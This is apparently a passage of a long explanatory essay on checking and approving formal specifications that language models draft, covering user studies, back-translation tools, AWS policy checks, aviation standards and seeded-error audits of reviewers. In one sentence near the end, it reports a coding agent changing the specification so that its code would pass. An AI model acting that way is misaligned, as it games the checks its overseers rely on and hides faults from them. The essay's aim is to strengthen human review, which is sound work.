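| keep-one, original order | `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | `[4, 1, 3]` | `[5, 6, 7]` |
| keep-one, sorted | `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | `[1, 3, 4]` | `[5, 6, 7]` |
| drop-all, original order | `[1, 3, 4]` | `[4, 3]` | `[5, 6, 7]` |
| drop-all, sorted | `[1, 3, 4]` | `[3, 4]` | `[5, 6, 7]` |

The system's first question to the client is whether `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` should give `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. Two of the four programs pass this test, the ones that keep one copy of each repeated number. The client says no, which eliminates both. The second question is whether `[4, 1, 1, 3]` should give `[3, 4]`. The client says no again, because the numbers should stay in their original order, and one program is left. A question about `[5, 6, 7]` would not help choose between the programs, because all four give the same output.

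Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 people. The study's table lists nine as academics, although Lahiri calls the participants professional developers. Each participant did three short Python tasks. For each task, GPT-3.5 had supplied four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to say which program was correct, if any was. In one task, they received all five programs straight away. In another, they first judged two test outputs as right or wrong. In the remaining task, they saw only the test inputs and typed the outputs themselves. The system then removed the programs that conflicted with their answers.

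| | No questions | Judged two outputs | Typed two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Self-reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), and so were both drops in mental load. The rise to 64% and the differences in time were not significant. Neither 84% nor 64% of 15 people is a whole number, so the averages probably leave out a few tasks.

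This is the best evidence that such questions help, but participants judged code. The tests served as partial specifications, and nobody saw a formula. The researchers also chose tests that each caught one or two of the faulty programs, so participants who answered correctly had only three or four programs left to compare. The shorter list must account for some of the improvement. Fakhoury and colleagues think the examples also helped people reason about the task. One participant in the group without questions struggled to ask what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they made up an example.

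A single question can provide most of the gain in accuracy if the user answers it correctly. Fakhoury and colleagues simulated a user who always answers correctly and ran the system on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. GPT-4's first-choice program was right for 67% of the problems without questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. Current models solve more of the problems without questions, so they have less room to improve.

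### When the answers are wrong, or nobody asks

TiCoder cannot recover from a user's mistakes. If a user wrongly approves or rejects an output, the system discards every correct program. One task in the study was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For `[1, 2, 4, 6]` the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 agreed that it was right, but half of those who had to type the output typed 3.

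That could mean people are better at judging an output than producing one. It could also mean they tend to agree with whatever they see. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have accepted a 3 just as readily. On a different task, everybody who saw a wrong output rejected it, but the case was easy because the input `Hello_world` has a capital letter and the function was supposed to accept only lowercase.

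Any tendency to say yes would lead users to approve wrong outputs, because many of the proposed outputs are wrong. In the original paper on the system, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first test matched the user's intent for 61% of MBPP problems, so a user who always said yes would have answered about four in ten first questions incorrectly. Newer models should propose fewer wrong outputs, but users would then get less practice at saying no.

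The more questions a user answers, the more likely it is that at least one answer is wrong. If a user answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting two right is 81%, and the chance of getting all five right in a series of five is 59%. A few well-chosen questions may therefore work better than a long series. Fakhoury and colleagues say that users must be able to skip a question they are unsure about.

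The system also can't generate a question about a misreading that all the candidates share. If the model writes 20 programs and all of them keep one copy of each repeated number, no test will show the client that the request could also mean dropping every copy. One remedy is to prompt a model for rival interpretations of the request first, and then for a program or specification for each. This works only if the interpretations include the one the client had in mind.

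### Asking about specifications instead of programs

The questions need one change before they can separate drafts of a specification. A program returns one output for each input, whereas a specification may allow several, so the reviewer has to ask whether an output is *acceptable*. A client who wants the elements two arrays share, in any order, will say yes to `[4, 5]`. That answer shouldn't eliminate a draft that also accepts `[5, 4]`. The answers then work as follows:

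- if the output is acceptable, discard the drafts that reject it;
- if it is unacceptable, discard the drafts that accept it;
- if the input can never occur, check that the precondition excludes it.

A client can't rule out a draft for being too weak by approving an output. The condition `all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)` accepts `[1, 3, 4]`, so it remains a candidate when the client approves that output. The client rules it out only by rejecting another output it accepts, such as `[1, 3]`. Questions about specifications should therefore include outputs that are probably wrong, and the altered outputs from the machine checks are a good source.

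The client's answers settle only the cases that the questions cover. A draft can agree with all six answers and still be wrong about the empty list, so approval of the six outputs isn't approval of the specification for every list. But the client can answer each question by knowing what the program is for, which isn't true of questions about the formula itself.

### Matching pieces of a formula to phrases in the request

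A reviewer who can read some of the notation may prefer to check a formula piece by piece. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for doing this in linear temporal logic. A model translates a sentence into a formula and lists which words each part of the formula came from. The user can correct, add or delete these pairs, and the model then translates the sentence again, keeping the user's pairs fixed.

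One of their examples is the sentence "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." In the formulas below, `G` means "at every step", `X` means "at the next step", `->` means "implies" and `|` means "or".

```
the tool's draft:      G( a -> X X b )
the writer's meaning:  G( a -> (b | X b) )
```

The draft translates "b must hold in the next two steps" as `X X b`, which requires b exactly two steps after a. The writer meant that b must hold either at the same step as a or at the next one. The phrase could also mean that b holds at both of the next two steps. A reviewer could easily miss the difference in a long formula, but has much less to compare when the phrase appears next to `X X b`. Replacing `X X b` with `b | X b` was enough for the model to produce the intended formula.

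To evaluate the tool, five experts wrote 36 sentences they expected to be difficult for a model, along with the intended formulas. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, translated 16 (44%) correctly on the first attempt. Cosler and colleagues then edited the pieces themselves, in at most three rounds per sentence, and got 15 more right, for a total of 31 (86%). The other five needed a formula written by hand.

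The people who made those edits had the correct formulas and knew which translations were wrong. The evaluation shows that correcting a piece usually corrects the whole formula, which is useful once somebody has found a fault. It didn't measure whether reviewers notice faults. It also didn't measure how long checking or rewriting takes, so the claim that checking pieces is much easier than rewriting a formula is untested.

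Piecewise matching should be good at finding omissions and additions. If a phrase in the request has no matching piece in the draft, the draft has left out something the client said. If a piece has no matching phrase, the model added it, and the client can say whether they want it. The method can't find a requirement that the client never stated, because neither the request nor the draft contains it.

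Matching each phrase of a description to a piece of the formula doesn't show whether the pieces fit together properly. Nine in ten of Kaufman and Murali's participants misjudged a faulty Python postcondition for shared elements, which had a piece for every idea in the description. Drawing lines from each phrase to its piece might have made the postcondition even more convincing. After checking the pieces, a reviewer still has to try the whole formula on an example.

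### Putting the formula back into ordinary language

A client who can't read formal notation needs a back-translation, a version of the formula in ordinary language to compare with the request. If the model writing the back-translation can see the request, it may describe what the formula ought to mean instead of what it means. The tool claimcheck is designed to prevent this by hiding the request from that model. Nada Amin built it for a hackathon in early 2026, as Fernanda Graciolli writes in *New open tool*.

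claimcheck works on lemmas, which here are statements that Dafny has proved about a program. Somebody claims that a certain lemma covers a certain requirement, and the tool checks the claim in two passes.

1. One model puts the lemma into English without seeing the requirement.
2. Another model compares the English with the requirement and either confirms the claim or disputes it.

For the requirement "The counter value is always non-negative," a lemma could assume that the counter is at least 0 and conclude the same thing. Dafny would prove it immediately. A faithful English translation would be "if the counter isn't negative, then it isn't negative," and comparing that with the requirement should show that the lemma proves nothing about the counter.

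The tool's documentation on Socket's *claimcheck* page gives results for 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas from five small applications. Eight of the lemmas were deliberately bad. Some were true of any program, some had weakened postconditions and some covered too few cases. Over three runs, the two-pass method gave the right verdict on 104 of 108 checks (96.3%). In one run each, a single model that did both steps in one prompt got 86.1%, and the coding agent Claude Code got 69.4%. Claude Code did worse than a tool that confirmed every claim, which would have scored 78%.

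The 96.3% is overall accuracy, not a detection rate. The three runs included 24 checks of bad lemmas, and the documentation doesn't show how many of the four errors were missed faults and how many were false alarms. If all four were missed faults, the tool caught 20 of the 24, or 83%. The documentation's explanation for the better score, the hidden requirement, is plausible, but the methods also differed in their models, prompts and number of calls. The benchmark is small, the tool's developers made it, and deliberately planted faults may be easier to find than the ones models produce by themselves.

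A larger study, which used faults that models actually produced, found a much weaker effect. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, which translates English statements about Java code into executable formulas. A model writes five candidate formulas and describes each one in English. A model acting as judge then compares each description with the original statement, checking that it includes every clause of the original and adds nothing. The judge gives a score from −1 to 1, and Monty drops candidates that average below 0.6 over eight rounds.

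One statement was that inserting an element into a list at any valid index should leave the new element at that position. One candidate required the index to be *less than* the size of the list, which excludes insertion at the end. Its description included this restriction, and it scored 0.525. Another candidate crashed whenever the inserted element was `null`, Java's marker for a missing value. Its description was a good sentence about indexes and elements that didn't mention `null`, and it received the top score of 1.

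That second result shows how back-translation fails. The description sounded like the request because it left out the detail that made the formula wrong.

Given one correct candidate and one incorrect one, Monty's check ranked the correct one higher about 66% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Asking a model to compare the formula directly with the request got 62%, and using a simple translation of the formula back into English got 61%. Back-translation alone therefore did not help in this study. The small advantage came from having the judge compare clause by clause while also seeing the method's documentation.

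The complete system does better because it also runs the candidates against the code. On 96 tasks with GPT-5.5, 88.5% of first attempts were correct, compared with 95.6% of the formulas that Monty returned. Most of that gain came from returning nothing for five tasks, since the number of correct formulas rose only from 85 to 87. Withholding doubtful formulas is still useful to an approver. A model had written most of the English statements from the correct formulas, so they were probably more complete than a client's request would be.

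When Monty finds one plausible candidate that the code satisfies and another that it violates, it looks for a case where the two differ and asks the user about it. In the insertion example, it asked about `null`, and the question exposed the fault that the English description had hidden. However, Liu and colleagues used the correct formula to simulate the user, and such questions rarely arose in their data.

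### Weak formulas in good English

*Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) uses back-translation at a later stage. A model writes both a program and a specification from one request. If the verifier rejects the pair, the paper's tool, ProofRover, changes either or both until they agree. It then treats the result as the developer's intent and translates it into English for the developer to inspect. The tool can also use tests, some of which the developer can mark as trusted.

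The running example is a method that finds the position of the first odd number in an array. The model's program returned −1 if there was no odd number, but its specification required the number at the returned position to always be odd, so the proof failed. ProofRover repaired the specification by adding a condition. The repaired version requires that if the result is a position in the array, the number there is odd and every earlier number is even.

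This sentence is accurate and easy to read, but the specification is far too weak. A program that returns −1 for every array satisfies it, because −1 is never a position in the array. Mirchev and colleagues include a trusted test that rules this program out by requiring the result for `[2, 3, 4]` to be at least 0. A developer who read only the English would have to notice that it leaves open what happens when the "if" condition is false. Mirchev and colleagues describe the English version as unambiguous, but readers often take "if" to mean "if and only if", an ambiguity the underlying formula doesn't have. They also report that their method raises the share of generated programs that verify, which is a doubtful measure of success here, since weakening a specification makes programs easier to verify against it.

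Experiments with people give little reason to expect that English alone will make reviewers more accurate. In the capture-the-flag study by Siu and colleagues, wording the formulas as text made no significant difference, and accurate comments didn't significantly help the Python programmers. Neither claimcheck's benchmark nor the experiments with Monty included human readers.

Back-translation is more promising for producing specific questions. Deciding whether a whole page of English seems right is much the same task that the participants in those studies had. If a tool instead reports that the request mentions insertion at the end of the list but the formula excludes it, the reviewer has one concrete difference to judge. The report is worth checking even if the tool is often wrong, as long as nobody treats the absence of a reported difference as approval.

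### Choosing among alternatives

Offering several drafts instead of one shows that the model made a choice, but it gives the reviewer more formulas to read without making any of them easier to read. In the TiCoder study, participants who chose from a list of five programs, with no questions to help them, were right only 40% of the time. Some ran only the programs that looked right to them at first. Specifications are shorter than programs, but small differences between them, such as one arrow, are at least as hard to see.

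The order of the list also matters. nl2spec runs the model several times, shows the most common translation and puts the others in a menu, with confidence scores based on how many runs produced each one. The scores measure how consistently the model translates a sentence. If it translates "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy nine times out of ten, that translation will score high, and a client who wants every copy removed will find that option last in the menu with a low score.

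The reviewer can choose among outputs instead. For `[4, 1, 1, 3]`, the four readings in the earlier table all give different results:

- `[4, 1, 3]`
- `[1, 3, 4]`
- `[4, 3]`
- `[3, 4]`

One choice from this list answers both questions that took TiCoder two rounds, and no output is favored for being the system's suggestion. The client also needs to be able to pick more than one output, since a client who doesn't care about order would accept both `[4, 3]` and `[3, 4]`. The list needs a "none of these" option too, because otherwise a client whose interpretation the model missed has to choose a wrong answer.

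### Answering before seeing the draft

A reviewer can also write down the expected outputs before opening the draft, so the draft can't influence them. A computer can then compare those outputs with what the draft accepts.

The group that typed outputs in the TiCoder study came close to this. Typing took no longer than judging, and participants reported about the same mental load. Lahiri adds that most participants preferred TiCoder to working without it, so people seem willing to answer a couple of questions. The typing group ended with 64% correct, compared with 84% for the group that judged outputs, but the difference was not significant.

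The lower score matters less for an approval step than it did in the study. When half of the participants typed 3 instead of 0, the system took their answers as final and discarded the correct program. In an approval step, that disagreement is useful because it prompts the client to check the answer. Either the client made a mistake, and sees it at once, or the client wanted the smallest gap *inside* the list, which "smallest missing number" doesn't rule out. The reviewer should ask the client about the mismatch rather than let a tool silently resolve it in favour of either side.

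When reviewers make the extra effort probably matters. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, people who had to type a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion missed more errors, probably because accepting took less effort. If reviewers have to write their expected outputs before seeing each draft, they do that work whether they accept or reject it.

A draft can still influence a reviewer who answered the question before seeing it. The pathologists in Rosbach's study made their own estimates first and still moved a little under half of the way toward the AI's. A client may likewise see `[1, 2, 3, 4]` in the draft and decide, sometimes correctly, that it was what they wanted all along. It helps to keep the original answer on record and ask the client why they changed it.

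People who choose their own examples may choose easy ones, such as `[5, 6, 7]`, and a client who doesn't know that the request is ambiguous has no reason to look for an example that exposes the ambiguity. A machine can instead look for inputs on which rival drafts give different outputs, and the client can supply the output for each input without seeing what any draft would give.

An engineer who knows the notation can commit to a key clause instead of an output, such as this one for a drop-all client:

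```
all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

This clause is too weak to be the specification, but it only needs to check the draft. The engineer asks the verifier to prove that any output the draft accepts also satisfies the clause. If the draft keeps one copy of each repeated element, the proof fails, with `[1, 2, 3, 4]` as a counterexample for the input `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`. If the draft is faithful, the proof should succeed, though the verifier may need help to find it. The engineer writes only one line but still chooses between the readings, which is the most important part of authorship. If the engineer has misunderstood the client, the clause will contain the same misunderstanding, so the client should still answer a question or two about outputs.

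## Running and auditing an approval step

Checks and questions do little good if a busy reviewer can skip them, so a team has to build them into the approval step and find out how many wrong drafts still get through. Amazon sells a service in which customers approve rules drafted by a model, and the service's documentation shows how such a step can work and where it can fail.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

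Amazon Bedrock, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets companies run language models in the cloud. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's rules, such as who can take parental leave. The rules are written in formal logic, and AWS calls a set of them a policy. A policy is a formal specification of what the chatbot may tell people, so if a rule is wrong, the service will confirm wrong answers or reject correct ones.

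AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* sets out the steps from document to working policy:

1. The customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models extract variables and rules from it.
2. The service generates a fidelity report on how well the rules match the document.
3. The customer reviews the rules and tests them on sample questions and answers.
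4. The customer saves a fixed version and attaches it to the chatbot.

Once the chatbot is running, models translate each answer into logic and a solver checks it against the rules. VALID means that the answer follows from the rules, INVALID means that it contradicts them, and SATISFIABLE means that it could be true or false depending on facts it leaves out.

The fidelity report splits the document into short numbered statements and links each rule to the statements that support it. The report also gives two scores from 0 to 1, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. Coverage measures how much of the document the policy represents, and accuracy measures how faithfully the rules represent it. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* tells customers to look for statements without rules, which suggest an omission, and rules without statements, which the model may have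 inferred. AWS also suggests sharing this view with the people who wrote the document, so they can confirm the policy matches their intent without reading the logic.

The links should help with omissions, which are hard to see in a formula. But a link only shows where a rule came from, and the rule can still differ from its source. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* accidentally provides an example. A handbook requires "12+ months" of service for parental leave, and the page offers this rule as the corrected version:

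```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

Under this rule, a full-time employee who has worked for more than 12 months is eligible. Most people would read "12+ months" as including exactly 12, but the rule doesn't prove that an employee with exactly 12 months is eligible. Another sample rule on the page, for a policy that should require 12 months, makes full-time employees with exactly 12 months *ineligible*. A fidelity report would link either rule to the right sentence, and a reader who checked only the link would approve the rule.

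### Approving repairs

In June 2026, AWS added a tool that repairs policies automatically (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*). The customer supplies the current policy, the source document and, optionally, an instruction. The tool tries changes until the customer's saved tests pass, then shows the changed rules beside the test results. The changes take effect only if the customer chooses "Accept changes" rather than "Discard changes".

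AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* walks through one repair. A policy wrongly confirms that a part-time employee with 8 months of service qualifies for parental leave, so one of its four tests fails. The tool proposes two changes:

```
delete:  if monthsOfContinuousService is at least 6,
         then isEligibleForParentalLeave is true
add:     if employmentStatus is PART_TIME,
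         then isEligibleForParentalLeave is false
```

All four tests now pass, and according to the walk-through, the customer should now accept. But the deleted rule also applied to full-time employees. Unless another rule covers them, the policy can no longer be used to prove that anybody is eligible, and a correct answer to a full-time employee with 8 months of service will be reported as SATISFIABLE instead of VALID. A better repair would have kept the rule and limited it to full-time employees. The other three tests still pass, so none of them can have depended on the deleted rule.

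A reviewer who read the two changes carefully might notice the loss, but AWS advises customers to "Trust Test results over the diff" (the list of changes). That is good advice when the tests are thorough, but four tests are not thorough, and the tool has already adjusted the rules to pass them. AWS acknowledges that such adjustments can make a rule differ from the source document, and recommends comparing the accuracy score before and after. Deleting a rule may not lower the accuracy score, because the remaining rules can all be accurate, but it is more likely to lower the coverage score.

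A customer can protect against this by keeping some tests out of the saved set and running them only after the tool has finished. At least one should have VALID as the expected result, at least one should have INVALID, and some should use a value exactly at a limit, such as 12 months of service.

The approval step also depends on how the customer configures the service. A chatbot can use either a numbered version, which never changes, or the working draft. If it uses the draft, an accepted repair goes live immediately. A program can also retrieve and apply a proposed repair through the API, without anyone looking at the review screen. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Automated Reasoning Safety Policy Tampering*, a rule that uses AWS's activity logs to detect suspicious policy changes, recommends giving only a few administrators permission to update these policies and enforcing an approval workflow.

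AWS has since extended the same arrangement to AI agents. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service, still in preview, in which a model drafts rules for what an agent may do. Before accepting a change, a team can see which of the agent's recorded actions the change would block. This helps the team find rules that are too strict, but a rule that is too weak may block nothing, and the empty list can falsely reassure them. Greenlight partly compensates by denying access by default and by searching for paths to resources that the team hasn't approved. According to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, AWS cautions that its proofs hold only for the rules and the system the customer specified.

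### What the 99% figure measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for Automated Reasoning checks, a figure it first published in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). A note in the post on policy refinement defines it as the share of correct results when the translation from English to logic is unambiguous. The figure therefore excludes ambiguous cases, and it measures how well the service applies a policy, not whether the policy is right. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes the 99% as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", which is a different quantity. None of these posts describes the test set.

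A service that enforced the wrong rule on parental leave could still score 99% on this measure by applying that rule correctly nearly every time. AWS appears to have published nothing on how often customers approve a wrong rule, how often they discard a bad repair, or whether the fidelity report helps them catch either.

The closest evidence comes from access control policies, which state who may use which files and services in a cloud system. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested the tool PolicySummarizer on people reviewing changes to such policies. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy was 39% without the tool and 93% with it, a much larger gain than Kaufman and Murali's Python programmers got from English comments.

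The difference may come from how the tool writes its summaries. It works out mathematically which requests a policy allows, and a language model then simplifies the result to make it readable. The tool measures how closely the simplified version matches the policy, by counting possible requests, and uses the exact version instead if the match is too poor. An ordinary back-translation lacks this check. Vatsa and colleagues found that language models explained policies fluently but could not reason about them precisely enough to be reliable. Their 93% figure comes from one part of one task, using their own tool, so AWS's customers might do better or worse with a fidelity report.

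### What aviation standards require

Aviation had rules on when people may rely on a tool's output long before language models existed. In 2011, the US standards body RTCA published DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and two companion documents, DO-330 on qualifying tools and DO-333 on formal methods. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety).

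Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. A team qualifies a tool by providing evidence that it works as intended, and DO-330 lists the evidence required at each of five qualification levels. The strictest level, for tools that could introduce an error into level A software, requires about as much evidence as level A software itself.

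A verifier could miss an error but can't introduce one, so it usually needs only the lowest level. If a team also uses the verifier's proofs to justify skipping other verification, the requirement rises by one level for software at levels A and B.

So if engineers verify a model's drafts as thoroughly as the standard requires for specifications written by people, nobody has to qualify the model. This helps because it is hard to see how anyone could produce the design evidence that the higher qualification levels demand for a large language model. But the team then can't use the model's good record as a reason to review its drafts less carefully, because it would be relying on the model, which would then need to be qualified.

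DO-333 addresses the approval of a formal specification more directly. If a team translates a requirement into formal notation to analyse it, someone must show by review or analysis that the formal version is a conservative representation of the original, so that proving the formal version is enough to establish the requirement. This test rules out specifications that are too weak, but not necessarily ones that are too strict. DO-333 also requires the team to justify its assumptions and to use a sound analysis method, meaning one that never reports a property as proved when it might be false.

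The standards also separate writing from checking. DO-178C treats verification as independent when someone other than the item's developer does it, or when a tool does it in that person's place. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence. When independence is required for a test of code against detailed requirements, the person who wrote the code cannot write the test.

None of the three documents mentions language models, and they leave some questions open:

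- An engineer who reads a model's draft is not its author, so the review may count as independent. But an engineer who also wrote the prompt and rewrote half of the draft looks more like its developer, and a cautious team would bring in a second person.
- A specification never flies, although code written to satisfy it does. A regulator would have to decide which qualification level applies to a model that drafts specifications without a full review.
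- The standards require a review and a record of it, but not a measurement of how many errors the reviewers find. A reviewer who has already seen the model's interpretation meets the definition of independence as long as somebody else produced it.

### Dividing the work between author and approver

A person should write the clauses where a fault would go unnoticed, but a model can write those where the verifier or a machine check would catch it.

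| Part of the specification | Who writes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The clause that settles which reading the client means | a person | a misreading can pass every machine check |
| Anything the program must never do | a person | a missing prohibition leaves nothing on the page to notice |
| Limits on the inputs | a model, and a person compares them one by one with the requirement | a limit that excludes too much hides other faults |
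| Routine clauses on ranges, types and sizes | a model, and a person approves them | altered outputs expose many of the faults |
| Loop conditions and proof hints | a model | the verifier rejects the wrong ones |

Two lines about parental leave, written by someone in the personnel department before uploading the handbook, would have exposed the bad repair: full-time staff with at least 6 months of service are eligible, and part-time staff are not.

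The model that drafts the specification should not also write the code. The team should give the code writer both the requirement and the approved specification, and ask it to report any conflict between them. The code writer should not have permission to change the specification, since Spiwack found his coding agent doing that. If a proof fails because the specification is wrong, the repair goes back through approval, however small. Someone other than the approver should correct rejected drafts, as Beck and colleagues suggest.

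### Keeping a record

A signature on a draft proves only that somebody clicked a button. A useful record would let a stranger repeat the review, as in this invented example:

```
requirement:       "remove duplicates", client's email of 4 May
draft:             model and version, prompt, date
written first:     [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] -> [1, 3, 4]
                   [] -> []
machine checks:    program returning an empty list: rejected
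                   altered outputs: 40 tried, 0 accepted
                   proof that only one output is allowed: not found
reviewer's change: added the clause on order; client confirmed it
approved text:     hash of the final specification
reviewer:          name, role, date, 14 minutes
```

The "written first" entry holds the outputs the client gave before seeing the draft, along with any later changes. The "not found" entry keeps anyone summarising the results from counting an inconclusive check as a pass.

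The hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the text, and changing even one character produces a different code. Comparing hashes before the final proof shows whether the verifier is using the specification that the reviewer approved. AWS returns a hash with each policy it creates. The time a reviewer spends is weak evidence of quality, but a hundred approvals at 20 seconds each would be worth investigating.

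When the team discovers months later that a specification is wrong, the record shows which check should have caught the error. The team can also add the error to a set used to test reviewers.

### Seeding errors to measure detection

A team normally learns only about the wrong drafts its reviewers catch. To measure the detection rate, someone has to add drafts with known errors to the review queue.

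Airports have done this for more than two decades through threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine occasionally merges a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener raises the alarm or clears the bag, the machine displays a message saying that the threat was artificial and whether the screener caught it. The airport learns what share of planted threats each screener finds, and screeners get practice with objects they would otherwise almost never see.

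That practice matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in simulated baggage images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a formula is a different task from scanning a bag, but errors in good drafts are also rare.

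For specifications, an audit could work like this:

1. Someone who doesn't review drafts collects faults that models really made and puts one into about every tenth draft. Each seeded draft must otherwise be correct.
2. The drafts go through the normal machine checks. Seeds that fail them drop out, because the audit should measure what the reviewer adds.
3. Reviewers know that seeded errors exist, but not where or how many.
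4. After the reviewer decides, the system reveals the seed and blocks that draft from going any further.
5. The auditor scores whether the reviewer noticed the fault and, separately, whether the reviewer repaired it correctly.
6. The auditor also reads a sample of the changes that reviewers made to unseeded drafts, to find correct drafts that they spoiled.

Small audits give imprecise results. Suppose that reviewers repair 14 of 20 seeded errors. The estimated repair rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. If approval must repair two-thirds of wrong drafts to match authorship, as in the earlier example, this audit doesn't show that reviewers repair enough, because their true rate could plausibly be 50%. If they kept repairing 70%, the team would need about 730 seeded errors to raise the lower end of the interval above two-thirds.

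Better reviewers can show sooner that their repair rate is above two-thirds. The next table gives the smallest number of repairs that puts the lower end of the interval above two-thirds. The last column gives the chance that reviewers with a true rate of 80% would reach that number.

| Seeded errors | Repairs needed to pass | Chance that 80% reviewers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 21% |
| 50 | 41 | 44% |
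| 100 | 77 | 81% |
| 200 | 147 | 99% |

A reviewer who reads ten drafts a day, one of them with a seeded error, sees 20 seeded errors in a month of 20 working days and needs five months to reach 100. Several reviewers can pool their results to reach 100 sooner, but the pooled rate may hide one weak reviewer. The calculation also treats each seeded error as an independent trial, so it understates the uncertainty if a reviewer repeatedly misses the same kind of fault.

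A small audit is better at detecting a failing approval step than at confirming that one works. If reviewers repair 8 or fewer of 20 seeded errors, the whole confidence interval for the repair rate lies below two-thirds, and the team can stop relying on the step after a month.

The seeded errors also help to estimate how many real ones remain. Software engineers have used this calculation since the 1970s:

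```
real errors in total = real errors found × seeded errors / seeded errors found
```

If the reviewers who found 14 of 20 seeded errors (70%) also found 7 real ones, the drafts contained about 7 × 20 / 14 = 10 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 3. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead of 70% gives a range of 1 to 8 missed errors.

### When seeded errors are too easy

All of these estimates assume reviewers find seeded errors as often as real ones. In baggage screening, a planted image can have odd edges where the software merged it with the bag, and screeners may learn to recognise images from the library. Seeded faults in specifications have similar problems. Someone inventing a fault is likely to change something visible, such as a number or a comparison sign, while many real faults are missing clauses. A clumsy edit can also leave a formula that no longer matches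 its comment.

Suppose that the 20 seeded errors were 10 clauses that contradict the requirement and 10 missing clauses, and that reviewers found all 10 contradictions but only 4 of the omissions. The overall rate is 70%. If four in five real errors are omissions, the rate on real errors is only 52%:

```
0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%
```

An audit should report each kind of fault separately and weight the results by how common each kind is in real drafts. The best faults to plant in test drafts are ones that a model produced and an earlier reviewer missed, discovered only through a failed proof or a customer's complaint. Even these are a biased sample, because they exclude faults that nobody has discovered. To look for those, the team can occasionally have someone write a specification from the requirement without seeing the approved one, then use the verifier to check whether the two are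 equivalent.

The team can also use the results by type to decide what to change. If reviewers find every contradiction but miss 6 in 10 omissions, they can keep approving stated input limits, but a person should write the clauses that reviewers tend to overlook. The team should then seed the same kinds of omission again to see whether fewer get through.
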